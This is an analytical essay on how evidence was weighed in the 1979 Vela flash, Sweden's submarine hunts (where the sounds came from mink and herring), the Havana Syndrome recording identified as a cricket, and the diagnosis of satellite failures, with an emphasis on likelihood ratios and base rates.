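| Three consultants to the CIA, October 1979 | Signals consistent with a nuclear explosion | Garwin: 2 to 1 in favour |
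| SRI International, January 1980 | Two meteoroids are not a credible cause; no firm view on other causes | Two meteoroids: once in a billion years |
| The CIA director's Nuclear Intelligence Panel, February 1980 | Findings redacted; its chairman reportedly had "no doubt it was a bomb" | None public |
| Los Alamos, May 1980 | "Strong evidence" of a nuclear explosion | None public |
| Sandia, May 1980 | Fully consistent with a low-yield explosion | None public |
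| Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), June 1980 | Evidence supports a nuclear explosion | One meteoroid: under 1 in 100 billion |
| Naval Research Laboratory (NRL), June 1980 | Most probably a nuclear explosion | None public |
| Mission Research, August 1980 | An explosion is much likelier than any alternative | None public |

The evidence is weaker than the number of assessments suggests, because nearly all of them depend on the same two recordings. A further study by the intelligence agencies, in December 1979, doesn't help establish whether there was an explosion, because the National Security Council had asked the agencies to assume that there had been one.

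The very small probabilities in the table are also easy to misread. DIA's figure of 1 in 100 billion applies to only one explanation, a single meteoroid. DIA could have turned it into odds for a bomb only by ruling out every other benign explanation, including any that nobody had thought of. The cause of the 1942 radar noise, for example, would not have been on any list.

The nuclear explanation also requires extra assumptions. The first pulse rose more slowly than in the French test of 1974, and the laboratories explained this by supposing that several tonnes of material surrounded the bomb, perhaps on a barge. In one model, 8,000 kg of material gives about the right delay. But that model treats the material as behaving like air, and in another, with 100 tonnes of sea water around a one-kiloton bomb, the first pulse disappears. A secret test on a barge is plausible, but assuming both a heavy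 barge and an early change in the background to fit the data somewhat lowers the starting probability of the nuclear explanation.

### Sound, sheep, the ionosphere and the aurora

What the case lacked was independent evidence from something other than the satellite. Four possible traces turned up.

The first was underwater sound, which NRL found on three hydrophones and linked to the flash. Jack Varona, a senior DIA official, said the signals were "unique to nuclear shots in a maritime environment" and came from shallow water between Prince Edward and Marion Islands, south of South Africa. According to a 2018 companion paper by De Geer and Wright, quoted in *More from a Ruina-panel Member* (Garwin, 2019), the signals lasted between 8 and 32 seconds, stood well above the background noise at about 12.5 hertz, and correlated between every pair of hydrophones.

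The underwater sound could be the best evidence of all, since debris near the satellite could not have caused it. But its weight depends on how often the hydrophones picked up similar sounds. The flash could have occurred anywhere in an area about 4,800 km across, and sound travels through water at about 1.5 km a second. Judged on arrival time alone, a sound arriving at any point in a period of almost an hour would therefore have matched some location in that area. If similar sounds occurred once a day, the probability of a chance match would be about 4%. If they occurred once an hour, it would be nearly 60%. A reliable bearing on the source would reduce both figures.

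NRL submitted its report on 30 June 1980, after the panel had reached its conclusion, and the report was still classified in 2018. Garwin wishes the panel had been able to use it. He thinks the acoustic data could be decisive but wants to see the details, because he once served on a committee that examined police recordings said to contain the gunshots from President Kennedy's assassination. The committee found that the recordings did not contain them.

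The second trace was radioactivity in sheep. Van Middlesworth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, regularly tested sheep thyroids from several countries, because the thyroid concentrates iodine, including the iodine-131 that nuclear explosions produce. He found iodine-131 in sheep slaughtered near Melbourne that autumn. Rain had fallen on their pasture on 26 and 27 September. To arrive in time for that rain, debris from the islands would have had to travel about 8,000 km at roughly 70 to 85 km an hour, which is plausible for high-altitude westerly winds.

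Panofsky visited the laboratory and concluded that its detector had no shielding and reacted to people walking past. De Geer and Wright reply that he mistook another instrument for the thyroid detector, which had four inches of lead around it. Van Middlesworth remeasured the samples in August 1980 and found that the signal had gone, as expected if it came from iodine-131, which loses half its activity every eight days.

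The iodine-131 in the sheep seems to be the strongest publicly available trace, because an atmospheric test should produce fallout downwind and the sampling programme already existed. But industry and medicine also use iodine-131, and although DIA planned to look for such a source, the published documents do not give the result. Sources also disagree about whether the sheep died in October, November or both, which affects how much iodine they must have absorbed. About 5% of the iodine from a September test would remain in late October, and only 0.5% in late November. Air Force sampling flights found no debris, and other sheep samples from the period, including an earlier Australian shipment, were normal. New Zealand scientists reported fresh fission products in rainwater, but withdrew the claim when they found that their samples were contaminated.

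The third trace was a ripple in the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper layer of the atmosphere. Two scientists at the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico detected one moving in an unusual northward direction at about the right time. DIA put the probability of such a coincidence at no more than 2%. The observation would multiply the odds of a test by at least 50 if every test of this size produced a detectable ripple at Arecibo, but only by about 5 if one in ten did. Nobody had calibrated the method for explosions this small. Garwin recalls telling a Los Alamos scientist that he had the geometry backwards, because a wave from the South Atlantic would reach Arecibo's two beams closer together in time than one from due south, not further apart. NRL also rejected any connection with the ripple, although it believed there had been an explosion.

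The fourth trace has the clearest explanation. TIROS-N, a weather satellite, passed through an intense shower of electrons over Antarctica about two minutes after the flash. Hones, Baker and Feldman (1981), in *Evaluation of Some Geophysical Events on 22 September 1979*, attributed the shower to a natural aurora. They worked at Los Alamos, where many colleagues favoured a nuclear explanation. TIROS-N had recorded 512 strong showers in 11 months of data, and one this intense could be expected on about 1% of its passes through the night-time aurora. Data from other instruments suggested that the aurora had started to brighten about three minutes before the flash, which would mean the flash could not have caused it.

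Hones and colleagues were more intrigued by a patch of light photographed from Syowa, a Japanese base in Antarctica. It appeared sometime between 4 seconds before the flash and 6 seconds after it. They described a chain of known physical effects by which a bomb's radio pulse would produce such a patch. But the aurora is often patchy at that hour, and lightning from a large storm south of Africa could have started the same chain.

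### Searching for confirmation after the event

All this evidence came from a search so wide that it could easily have found something suggestive by chance. After 22 September, investigators looked for anything unusual in satellite data, hydrophone recordings, magnetometer traces, radio signals, camera film, rainwater and tree leaves. If they examined 30 independent records, for example, and each had a 2% chance of showing a suggestive coincidence that night for natural reasons, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%.

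The records without a trace also have to be counted as evidence. Suppose each of the 30 records had a 10% chance of showing a trace if there was a real test, and a 2% chance if there wasn't. One trace would then multiply the odds of a test by 0.10 / 0.02 = 5. Each blank record would multiply them by 0.90 / 0.98, so 29 blanks together would divide them by about 12. Overall, the search would multiply the odds of a test by about 0.4, making it evidence against a test even though it found one apparent confirmation.

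Garwin makes a similar complaint about DIA. He says its representative used a method in which any random data, whether for or against an explosion, would have added support for one.

A blank record is evidence against a test only if the instrument could have detected one, and many could not. Hones and colleagues found that several of the most useful cameras and radio receivers had been switched off or were in the wrong mode. They also found no recognisable signal in Honolulu's magnetic records from Pacific explosions of more than a megaton, so a normal magnetic record from Marion Island is very weak evidence against a test. A fair search would have established in advance which records a two-kiloton explosion should affect and how often each showed the same thing on other nights. When Hones and colleagues checked other nights for TIROS-N, its data no longer seemed to confirm a test.

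The panel may have dismissed the other evidence too readily. Alvarez wrote in his memoirs that it had "quickly discarded" what he called "a wild assemblage of sensors". One trace can be good even if most are weak, so the evidence from the sheep and the underwater sound deserved separate examination.

Garwin and his critics disagree less than their conclusions suggest. He calls Wright and De Geer's article a "good paper" and says new evidence could change his view. He told the CIA in 1979 that it was too soon to judge, and offered odds of 2 to 1 only because his hosts had to tell the president something. On the panel he saw many zoo signals, learned how far the second pulse departed from those of earlier explosions, and waited for confirmation that never came. In his view this was enough to reverse the odds. Wright and De Geer's strongest answer is that the panel judged the second pulse by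 comparing readings from a faulty old satellite with readings the same satellite made when it was newer. This removes a good part of Garwin's reason for changing his mind. On the public evidence, a test seems somewhat more likely than not, but the classified sound data could change that probability a lot in either direction.

### Was the panel's report a whitewash?

Varona called the panel's report a "white wash, due to political considerations". The administration had a motive for one, because Carter had brokered the peace treaty between Egypt and Israel six months before the flash, and an Israeli test could have forced him to consider sanctions. Leonard Weiss, who worked for Senator John Glenn, recalls a senior State Department official telling him that Weiss's reputation would be destroyed if he kept calling the flash a nuclear test. Carter wrote in his diary in February 1980 of a "growing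 belief among our scientists" that Israel had tested a bomb.

This shows that a verdict of "probably not" was convenient and that at least one official tried to silence a critic, but not that the panel slanted its findings. Evidence of slanting would be an instruction from the White House, a draft that changed after political contact, or testimony from a member. Burr and Cohen believe there was a test, but none of the documents they describe is an instruction to reach a particular answer. Garwin denies any pressure and says that he and the members he knew well would have resigned rather than distort their findings. His denial is weak evidence on its own, because a participant would probably say this either way.

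Other details are stronger evidence against the charge that the panel's members wrote what the White House wanted. Ruina, the panel's chairman, gave the government information from an Israeli missile engineer at MIT that pointed to Israel, which would have been odd if he was trying to protect Israel. Press wrote in January 1980 that further research might still confirm an explosion. He also consulted the Naval Research Laboratory (NRL), which became the panel's most persistent opponent. Berman, who was NRL's director of research at the time, recalls in *The VELA Incident* (2019) that Press invited him to the White House and briefed him on the flash. Politics may have influenced which questions the panel received and how the administration used the answers, but the charge against the members remains unproven.

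### What is agreed, and what could settle it

The two sides agree that both bhangmeters responded to light, that the first pulse looked like one from a nuclear explosion, that the second showed an unusual mismatch, and that the sampling flights found no debris. The US agencies never reached a consensus on the cause, according to Cohen and Burr, who reported on a 2019 conference of many of the former officials.

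The most useful unpublished record is probably NRL's report of about 300 pages. If it includes the original hydrophone data, specialists could check the timing and direction of the sounds and count how often similar ones occurred on ordinary days. Vela 6911's recording of the Chinese atmospheric test of October 1980 would also help, if the satellite detected it. If the recording showed the same mismatch between the sensors, it would remove the panel's main argument, because that explosion was confirmed. The comparison would be inexact because the Chinese bomb was hundreds of times more powerful and its second pulse would have come much later.

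Neither record would show who was responsible. In October 1979 Gerard Smith, Carter's representative on nuclear proliferation, told a congressional committee that the government had no evidence against South Africa and "an equal amount of evidence that Israel was responsible, i.e., none". The case against Israel has grown since then, but it consists mostly of second-hand statements, including a CBS report whose sources were a banned book and an Israeli politician. A South African or Israeli document describing the test, such as a ship's log or a technical report on the bomb's performance, could show both that a test took place and who carried it out.

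## Recorded sounds blamed on an enemy: Swedish waters and Havana

Underwater recordings may yet settle the Vela case, but in Sweden they misled the navy for years. During the 1980s and early 1990s, the navy attributed two recorded sounds to foreign submarines. Mink had made one, and herring very probably made the other. In 2017, American officials linked a sound recorded in Havana to attacks on their diplomats, and two biologists later identified it as a cricket. But some of the submarine and attack reports linked to these sounds also rested on other evidence, which the animals did not explain.

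### One real submarine and many suspected ones

In 1981 a Soviet submarine, U 137, ran aground near a secret naval base in south-eastern Sweden. The Soviet Union blamed a navigation error, but a Swedish commission concluded in 1995 that the submarine had entered deliberately and had carried nuclear weapons, according to The Independent. So Sweden had good reason to look for other submarines. Magnus Wahlberg, who was 13 at the time and later became a marine biologist, told Radiolab (2021) that the navy received a lot of money to protect the coast. The navy began listening for submarines, because sound travels well in water.

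In October 1982 the navy hunted for submarines in Hårsfjärden, a bay near Stockholm, and in 1983 a government commission named the Soviet Union as the intruder. A later inquiry (Swedish government, 2001) found that this accusation had a weak basis and that nothing had since strengthened it. Vice-Admiral Bror Stefenson, the commission's military expert, had written in his diary that, except in the case of U 137, the armed forces had no proof of who was responsible.

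Later analysis nevertheless started from the accusation. The Swedish government's *Omprövning av ubåtsfrågan* (2001), a chapter of the same inquiry, describes a December 1987 report by the Supreme Commander, Bengt Gustafsson. His staff argued that many of the indications were alike, which suggested one type of equipment and therefore one country, and that only the Soviet Union could have built it. Prime Minister Ingvar Carlsson had a small group of officials check the argument. They thought submarines had probably been present but found no good basis for naming a country. They also pointed out that nobody had shown the recorded sounds came from a submarine.

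### The "typical sound"

The navy's hydrophones (underwater microphones) kept picking up a noise that analysts called *typljudet*, the typical sound. Wahlberg has compared it to "someone frying bacon", according to IFLScience. The navy collected about 80 examples and gave every one the top rating on a six-point scale, a rating that meant foreign underwater activity had taken place.

The staff's reasoning about similar indications helps explain why the sound seemed convincing. Naval analysts were looking for machines, and a noise that recurs in the same form for years could well come from one kind of machine, though it could just as well come from one kind of animal.

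The way the navy searched also made its theory hard to disprove. A naval analysis group used earlier indications to forecast where and when submarines would appear. Ships went there, listened, and usually found something within a couple of days. The same group then judged whether its forecasts were right, and strict secrecy kept others from checking. The Swedish government's inquiry calls this a perfect feedback loop. Anna Christensen, who dissented from part of the 1995 commission's report, had similarly objected that the hunt itself might have produced the observations that seemed to justify it.

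A second sound was like that of a propeller. Analysts called it compressed cavitation (cavitation is the formation and collapse of bubbles around a fast-moving blade). The navy recorded it six times in 1992 and several times in 1993, and largely because of it the Supreme Commander reported at least three definite intrusions in each year. In his 1993 report, he said the analysis left no possibility other than foreign submarines. In late July 1994, someone saw a mink swimming near one of the navy's new listening buoys, and tests showed that swimming mink had made the sound in many cases. The armed forces withdrew all the intrusions reported for 1993 and two of the three for 1992.

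Mink did not explain the typical sound. Brändström (2000), in *Minkar eller ubåtar i den svenska ubåtsjakten*, found that newspapers often mentioned the typical sound and the mink sounds together and seem to have confused them. The 1995 commission proposed further work on the typical sound, which some people already suspected had a biological source.

### The biologists and the herring

In 1996 the military called in Wahlberg and Håkan Westerberg, of Sweden's National Board of Fisheries, according to Rigby's Encyclopaedia of the Herring. They suspected herring because the fish has a duct from its swim bladder, the gas-filled organ that controls buoyancy, to its anal opening, and can squeeze out a stream of small bubbles. Most fish with a swim bladder don't have this duct.

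Wahlberg bought a herring from a shop, pressed it and recorded the noise. In IFLScience's account, he played the recording to naval staff and it matched what they had been hearing. A match by ear with one dead fish is fairly weak evidence, but later work on live fish supports it. Wilson, Batty and Dill recorded captive herring, which produced rapid bursts of pulses, with each burst lasting 0.6 to 7.6 seconds. The Pacific herring's pulses ranged from 1.7 to 22 kHz. Atlantic herring, the species found in Swedish waters, also made such bursts, and video showed bubbles leaving the anal duct at the same time.

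These studies cannot show that herring made every one of the navy's recordings. But a recording's value as evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the sound is with a submarine present than without one. If shoals near a hydrophone make the sound one night in five whether or not a submarine is there, hearing it leaves the odds of a submarine unchanged. *Sounds produced by herring (Clupea harengus) bubble release* (2003) notes, however, that herring often release gas when frightened. A passing submarine might frighten them, but so might the patrol boats looking for it. If the boats did, some of the hunts may have caused the sounds that were taken as evidence of a submarine, as Christensen feared.

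The Swedish government's inquiry concluded that none of the typical sounds recorded in Swedish territory deserved the top rating any longer. Grouping its annual figures by period shows how much depended on them:

| Period | Indications given the top rating | Typical sounds among them | Left without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–1986 | 61 | 3 | 58 |
| 1987–1991 | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| 1992–1995 | 39 | 38 | 1 |
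| 1996–2000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 125 | 61 | 64 |

Discounting the herring sounds therefore removes almost all of the best-rated evidence from the 1990s but almost none from the years just after U 137. The popular story that Sweden spent a decade chasing fish fits only the later period. People also kept reporting suspected activity after the navy could recognise herring, contrary to IFLScience's claim that reports of hostile intruders stopped then. There were 104 reports in 1996 and 92 in 1997, although none was good enough to confirm an intrusion.

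### Intrusions that herring do not explain

The 64 remaining indications can't be counted as 64 intrusions, because an indication could get the top rating soon after it was reported, whereas the armed forces needed much more analysis to confirm an intrusion. Besides U 137, their list of confirmed cases contains Hårsfjärden in 1982, Kappelshamnsviken in 1987, Hävringe in 1988 and 1992, and Simrishamn in 1990. The 1995 commission's list adds Klintehamn in 1986.

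The 1988 Hävringe case is one of the strongest. Swedish submarines had reported contacts in the area for several days. On 2 June a minehunter's sonar picked up an echo from a nearly motionless object 20 to 30 metres long. Patrol boats attacked it with 36 anti-submarine grenades and 32 depth charges. If the object had been a rock, the minehunter should have found the echo again afterwards, but it could not. Just under 20 minutes later, a large mass of air boiled up to the surface. The water in it contained no mud, and a seismological station had recorded no late explosion. Later tests ruled out gas from the seabed, and investigators thought a submarine had probably blown air through one of its tanks.

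The navy also found a track about 250 metres long on the seabed and took it for the mark of a small submarine. Two outside experts later concluded that a ship's anchor had made it. The 2001 inquiry kept the finding that at least one foreign submarine had been there, which seems reasonable because the sonar echo and the air did not depend on the track. But even a contact the navy thought good enough to attack could be part of the seabed. It attacked a rock formation during the same operation, and three of its five attacks in 1990 turned out to be on uncharted rocks or wrecks.

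The remaining evidence includes a reported sighting and physical damage that herring or mink could not have caused. The Swedish government's commission report (1995) describes several people on a minesweeper who watched a periscope from about 300 metres as it turned towards them, moved off and sank. In the mid-1980s someone put a mined area off northern Sweden out of action, and the commission said that blows from a hard object had damaged electrical equipment at great depth, according to The Independent.

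The evidence that foreign submarines entered Swedish waters in the 1980s is stronger than the evidence of whose they were. The 1995 commission could not identify the intruders' nationality. A group appointed by the foreign ministry in 1996 then looked at motives and, according to Tunander, concluded that the Soviet Union and its allies had the strongest military ones. A motive makes Soviet intrusions more likely but can't identify a particular submarine. After U 137, the only confirmed intruder of known nationality was a West German submarine that strayed into Swedish waters near Simrishamn in 1990. West Germany reported the mistake itself. Swedish surveillance had been unable to verify the intrusion, at a time when the navy was mistaking shoals of fish for submarines.

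### The cricket on the Havana recording

In late 2016 American diplomats in Havana began reporting ear pain, vertigo and trouble thinking, often after hearing a strange noise. In October 2017 the Associated Press (AP) published a few seconds of a high-pitched squeal that embassy staff had recorded. White House chief of staff John Kelly urged Cuba to stop the attacks, according to Voice Media Group.

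In *Recording of "sonic attacks" on U.S. diplomats in Cuba spectrally matches the echoing call of a Caribbean cricket*, Stubbs and Montealegre-Z (2019) compared the AP recording with calls of the Indies short-tailed cricket. Both buzzed at about 7 kHz. They also matched in pulse rate, the steadiness of that rate, the spread of energy across frequencies, and the number of oscillations per pulse. The pitch fell slightly within a pulse, which is characteristic of how crickets make sound.

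The pulses on the AP recording, however, had an irregular structure that no insect produces. Stubbs and Montealegre-Z suspected echoes, since the cricket recordings were made outdoors and the diplomats had presumably recorded theirs inside a building. An echo that travels an extra 2 metres arrives about 6 milliseconds late, which is enough to blur a rapid train of pulses. To test this, they played the cricket's call through a loudspeaker indoors and recorded it again. The result was almost indistinguishable from the AP recording.

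This is much stronger evidence than a resemblance by ear. There is no reason a device built to harm people would share so many details of a cricket's call, and the indoor test could have failed. Cuban officials had proposed a different cricket in 2018, but its short chirps did not match the continuous sound, according to Newswise. However, naturalists had recorded the Indies short-tailed cricket only in Jamaica and Grand Cayman, not in Cuba, which leaves some doubt about the exact species but much less about whether the sound came from a cricket.

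Alexander Stubbs told Zimmer (2019) that he could say "fairly definitively" only that the published recording was of a cricket. He did not claim to know what had happened to the diplomats. According to Inverse, investigators at the time had not ruled out microwave devices, ultrasonic weapons, biological agents or mass hysteria. The recording had been the main public evidence for a sonic weapon, so that theory lost most of its support. But a patient who heard a cricket may still have been injured by something else, and nobody can check the sounds that went unrecorded.

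### What made people ill?

The US government calls the cases anomalous health incidents. More than 1,000 people worldwide have reported one, according to Blick's *Mysteriöses Havanna-Syndrom*. In 2020 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences judged that directed, pulsed radio-frequency energy was the most plausible of the mechanisms it had considered for the early cases. An intelligence panel said in 2022 that pulsed electromagnetic energy could "plausibly" explain some of them. The most plausible mechanism the committee considered could still be improbable, and neither group identified a weapon or anyone who had used one.

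The National Intelligence Council's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents* (2023) found it "very unlikely" that a foreign adversary was responsible. Five of the seven agencies reached this conclusion with at least moderate confidence, and the other two said "unlikely" with low confidence. HSToday's *Intelligence Community Agencies Find It Unlikely That Foreign Adversary Caused 'Havana Syndrome'* adds that the agencies thought medical understanding of the cases had shifted since the first reports and also pointed away from an adversary.

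The National Intelligence Council's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents, as of December 2024* (2025) kept the main conclusion, but two of the seven agencies now disagreed more strongly, both with low confidence:

- One saw a "roughly even chance" that a foreign country had used a novel weapon against a small group of the victims.
- The other saw the same chance that a foreign country had developed such a weapon, but thought it unlikely that anyone had used it in the reported incidents.

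According to KEYT, they had changed their minds because of new intelligence that a foreign country's research on directed energy was "making progress". An official told the Miami Herald that all the agencies still agreed no intelligence linked a foreign actor to any particular incident.

These positions are easier to compare if the probability of an attack is written as the chance that a usable weapon exists multiplied by the chance that, if it does, someone used it on these people. Suppose new intelligence raises the first figure from 10% to 50%. An analyst who puts the second at 10% raises their estimate of an attack from 1% to 5%, and still thinks one very unlikely. An analyst who puts it at 90% goes from 9% to 45%. Analysts can learn a lot from the research programme about whether a weapon exists, but much less about whether anyone used it.

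The same applies to a device that the government secretly bought for more than $10 million near the end of the Biden administration. It produces pulsed radio waves and contains some Russian parts, according to Lillis (2026), in *Gabbard rescinds Biden-era intel assessments that were skeptical about 'Havana Syndrome'*. If it can injure someone at a distance, sceptics are wrong to call such a portable weapon science fiction, but that would not show that anyone had pointed one at a diplomat.

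### Objections from patients and critics

Many patients believe that the government already has clear intelligence against Russia and has ignored it. In Congress, Crawford (2024) said in *Investigating the Intelligence Community's Conclusions on Anomalous Health Incidents* that the 2023 assessment "lacked analytic integrity". After the January 2025 assessment, he complained in a House Intelligence Committee statement (2025) that a highly irregular process served to produce what intelligence leaders wanted to hear.

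Lillis reports that William Burns, who ran the CIA under Biden, took the job expecting to find Russia responsible, began a broad investigation, and gradually changed his mind as his analysts found no definitive evidence. This makes it harder to believe that the CIA's leadership had settled on its conclusion before investigating, though it does not prove the analysts right.

The medical evidence is also disputed. In 2024 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) compared brain scans of patients with those of healthy people in similar work and found no significant differences. A patient advocate who asked for the study's retraction says his own re-analysis found weaker connections in one brain network among patients who fitted a narrower definition (lenbermd, 2026, *Much Awaited Memo from Tulsi Gabbard, But No New IC Assessment*).

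The objection has some force, because officials say that other causes explain the vast majority of the cases. Suppose only one patient in ten had a real injury, and it shifted a brain measurement by a full standard deviation. The average for all patients would then shift by a tenth of a standard deviation. Researchers would need roughly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that, far more than any study of these patients has had. But choosing a subgroup and a brain network after the results are known makes a chance finding more likely, as it did in the search for traces of the Vela flash. Even a real difference would not show what caused it, and doctors may never be able to tell, because some patients were first tested long after their symptoms began.

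### The assessments withdrawn in 2026

At a congressional hearing in March 2026, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard and the heads of the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency agreed that the government should withdraw the 2025 assessment. Global News' *'Havana syndrome' report doubting foreign role was flawed* calls the agreement unanimous but also reports that the CIA's director deferred to Gabbard.

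In June she rescinded both the 2023 and the 2025 assessments. Her office's memo said the assessments had left out relevant intelligence, suppressed alternative analysis and relied on an ethically flawed medical study. It also said officials had limited intelligence collection to preserve a conclusion based on "absence of evidence".

The last charge matters most for the probability of an attack. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% probability of an attack and thinks a thorough search would have a 90% chance of finding some trace of a real campaign. Finding nothing lowers the probability to about 2%. If officials had restricted the search so much that the chance of finding a trace was only 30%, finding nothing lowers the probability only to about 15%. If the memo's account is accurate, it is a good reason to trust the old conclusion less, but it gives no new reason to believe in an attack.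 However wrong the researchers' treatment of patients in the medical study was, it does not by itself make the scans inaccurate.

A Canadian report of 2024 also found no malicious act and pointed to existing medical conditions, environmental factors and ordinary illnesses. But it cited the American assessment of 2023, so it is only partly independent confirmation. Seventeen plaintiffs are still suing the Canadian government, accusing it of playing down their illness.

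The memo set no date for a replacement, and none seems to have appeared by early October 2026. In *Pentagon vs. the Intelligence Community on Havana Syndrome*, lenbermd writes that the Pentagon has moved its team on the incidents from its policy office to its research office. Biddle (2026) reports in *Company That Bragged It Could Track U.S. Spies Hired to Investigate "Havana Syndrome"* that a government task force has hired Anomaly 6, a company that tracks mobile phones.

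Phone data could help show whether Russia was involved. A new book by two CBS producers argues that Russia was behind at least some of the incidents, and iefimerida's *«Σαν να με χτυπούσαν με ρόπαλο στο κεφάλι»*, which summarises a *Guardian* article about the book, mentions evidence linking Russian agents' phones to the incidents. Russia denies using such weapons. How strongly a phone near an incident suggests Russian involvement depends on how often the same agents were near American officials who stayed well. The Vela investigators needed to ask a similar question about their underwater sounds, and phone records should make it easier to answer.

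The book also notes that many victims worked on matters of interest to Russia. A Russian campaign would produce this pattern, but officers who work on Russia may also be quicker to suspect it of causing their illness. To distinguish between these explanations, investigators would need to know how many colleagues in the same jobs had similar symptoms but never reported them.

### Giving outside specialists the data

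In both countries, a real threat made the hostile explanation seem natural. A Soviet submarine had run aground in Sweden, and American diplomats in Havana were working in a country long hostile to their own. Analysts were right to account for this in their base rates, but they should not have also relied on that expectation to identify unfamiliar sounds when other people already knew the sounds that animals make.

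Secrecy delayed those people in Sweden. The navy first gave a typical sound its top rating in 1984, and the biologists arrived in 1996. The Havana recording became public in October 2017, and Stubbs and Montealegre-Z presented their analysis 15 months later. Other differences between the cases may explain part of the gap, but a published recording can reach experts whom nobody thought to consult. An organisation that consults confidentially has to guess what the cause might be before it knows which expert to call, and few naval officers would have thought of a fish biologist. Nobody had to choose Stubbs, who heard the Havana recording and was reminded of insects he had come across during fieldwork in the Caribbean.

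The navy had reasons to keep its recordings secret, since they can show an enemy where the hydrophones are and how well they work. But a biologist doesn't need to know where or when a hydrophone picked up a sound. A navy could remove those details and give short clips to a few specialists in marine life, mixed with recordings of known submarines and known animals. The specialists' answers on the known clips would show how often they were wrong. The best time to do this is before a new sound is added to the rating scale, because afterwards officers have operations, budgets and public accusations to defend.

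Outsiders are not always necessary. The navy's own people identified the mink once they had a buoy close enough to show what was swimming beside it. Outsiders are also less useful when nobody has recorded the right data. Scientists from outside the intelligence agencies have examined the health incidents several times and still disagree, partly because the tests they had were done weeks or months late. Embassy doctors could help them by examining each new patient within hours, following a protocol set in advance, and by running the same tests on colleagues who feel well.

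## Satellite failures: attack, space weather or a broken part

Engineers almost never get to examine a failed satellite. They work from telemetry, the readings such as voltage, temperature and orientation that a satellite radios to the ground, and it often stops when they most need it. STEREO, a NASA mission to study the Sun, had three failures of the units that measure how a spacecraft is turning. According to a NASA review, engineers traced the first, in 2007, to contamination that had shorted a connector. Two more units failed in 2014 and sent too little telemetry for a firm diagnosis. NASA lost the spacecraft soon after the last failure.

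Newer satellites send far more data than older ones. The two GRACE Follow-On satellites transmit about 80,000 parameters at each contact with a ground station, according to *Explaining Satellite Anomalies*, which describes work at the German Space Operations Center. But these readings are little help if no instrument on board can detect a debris impact or a laser. Investigators record the cause as "unknown" in the vast majority of cases, according to the National Research Council's *Spacecraft Anomalies*.

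Very different causes can also produce the same symptom. McKnight (2017), in *Examination of Spacecraft Anomalies Provides Insight into Complex Space Environment*, gives the example of a solar array that suddenly loses power. A piece of debris may have destroyed part of it, or built-up electric charge may have short-circuited it. Hostile acts lengthen the list:

| Cause | What it does | Evidence that would point to it |
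|---|---|---|
| Surface charging | Charge from the surrounding plasma builds up and jumps as a spark | The satellite has just left the Earth's shadow |
| Radiation | A particle flips a bit in a computer, or a long exposure wears out electronics | Particle counts were high |
| Debris or a meteoroid | An impact breaks a part or sets off an electrical surge | The satellite's orientation shifts at the same instant |
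| A bad part | It fails in normal use | The same part has failed elsewhere |
| A wrong command | The satellite does what its controllers mistakenly told it to do | The command log matches the behaviour |
| Jamming | Radio noise drowns the link | The link recovers outside the jammer's range |
| A cyber attack | An intruder sends commands or alters software | The satellite obeyed commands that no controller sent |

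A satellite carries out malicious and mistaken commands in the same way. Investigators can tell them apart only from records on the ground, which an intruder may have altered. A solar burst can also look like jamming, as one did in 1967.

### From symptom to cause

Darren McKnight, an engineer who has compiled his own list of debris events, has said in papers and workshop talks that investigators should begin by putting the symptoms in chronological order. When the Japanese X-ray observatory Hitomi broke up in 2016, it was tumbling and surrounded by fragments, and early reports attributed the breakup to a debris impact. Its operators soon established that the spin had come first. A software fault had made the satellite speed up its rotation instead of slowing it, and the rotation then tore pieces off. The order of events ruled out debris as the trigger but could not have ruled out sabotage,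 because a malicious command to spin would have produced the same sequence.

Investigators then check conditions in space at the time and place of the failure. Sparks from built-up charge are most likely when solar activity is declining and when a satellite comes out of the Earth's shadow. A match with such conditions is useful evidence but not conclusive. Suppose that 10% of days are stormy and that 40% of charging failures happen on those days. A storm on the day of the failure is then four times as likely if charging was the cause as it is if an adversary attacked on a random day. But if the adversary always waited for a storm, a storm would be 2.5 times as likely with an attack as with charging. An adversary could do this because the clouds of particles that cause the biggest storms usually take more than a day to reach the Earth, and forecasters publish warnings.

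Software has helped with this check for decades. *Spacecraft Environmental Anomalies Expert System* (Koons and Gorney, 1994) describes a program that picks the most probable cause from a list of environmental causes, such as surface charging. The program is useful to an engineer who already knows that the environment was responsible, but it can't establish this because its list doesn't include faulty parts or hostile acts.

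Debris is harder to check. Low orbits contain more than 500,000 fragments at least 5 to 10 millimetres across, but the catalogue lists only about 18,000 objects, so finding no known object nearby is weak evidence against an impact. McKnight therefore asks for either a visual inspection or two related observations at the same moment. For example, if a solar array loses 20% of its power just as the satellite twists slightly, an impact is the likely cause. This standard is sensible, and stricter than the one the Vela panel applied when it suggested a meteoroid as the cause of the 1979 flash. Studies that match anomalies to altitudes offer weaker support. *Orbital Debris Hazard Insights from Spacecraft Anomalies Studies* (McKnight, 2015) mentions early attempts that found a good correlation with catalogued debris, but many of the same altitudes are also crowded with satellites, so more failures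 would be expected there even without debris.

Even two observations may mislead, because an impact can turn a little of the satellite into plasma. The plasma can then discharge and cause an electrical surge that looks like the result of ordinary charging. McKnight writes that unless the satellite carries a flash detector or an accelerometer, the case for such an impact will be circumstantial and rest mostly on ruling out other causes.

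Comparing a failed satellite with its sister satellites can be a better way to find the cause. McKnight's paper doesn't include this step, but The Space Review's *The origins and evolution of the Defense Support Program (part 2)* gives good examples from DSP, the US satellites that detect missile launches. In October 1976, a satellite called F-6 lost one of the units that decoded its commands. The same problem had plagued all the earlier satellites, and engineers apparently traced it to the unit's power supply. Without that history, the failure of a secret decoder might have suggested interference with the command link.

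Worn parts in different satellites tend to fail on different days, whereas a storm, a mistaken command or an attack can disable several satellites within an hour. A shared weakness doesn't rule out an attack, since satellites with the same software also share any flaw that a hacker could use.

Finally, investigators look at the history of the suspect part and try to reproduce the failure on the ground. Boxes in DSP's power and attitude-control systems failed during tests in 1975 and 1977, and engineers found weak bonds in integrated circuits from one supplier. Replacing the suspect parts cost $1.5 million. If the boxes had failed in orbit instead, the satellites might simply have stopped responding. In 2016, a workshop of specialists helped trace a NASA spacecraft's trouble to a capacitor, according to slides from Integrity Applications, McKnight's employer at the time. A ground test of this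 kind shows that a part can fail in a certain way. It is weaker evidence that the part failed that way in orbit if many other causes would have produced the same telemetry.

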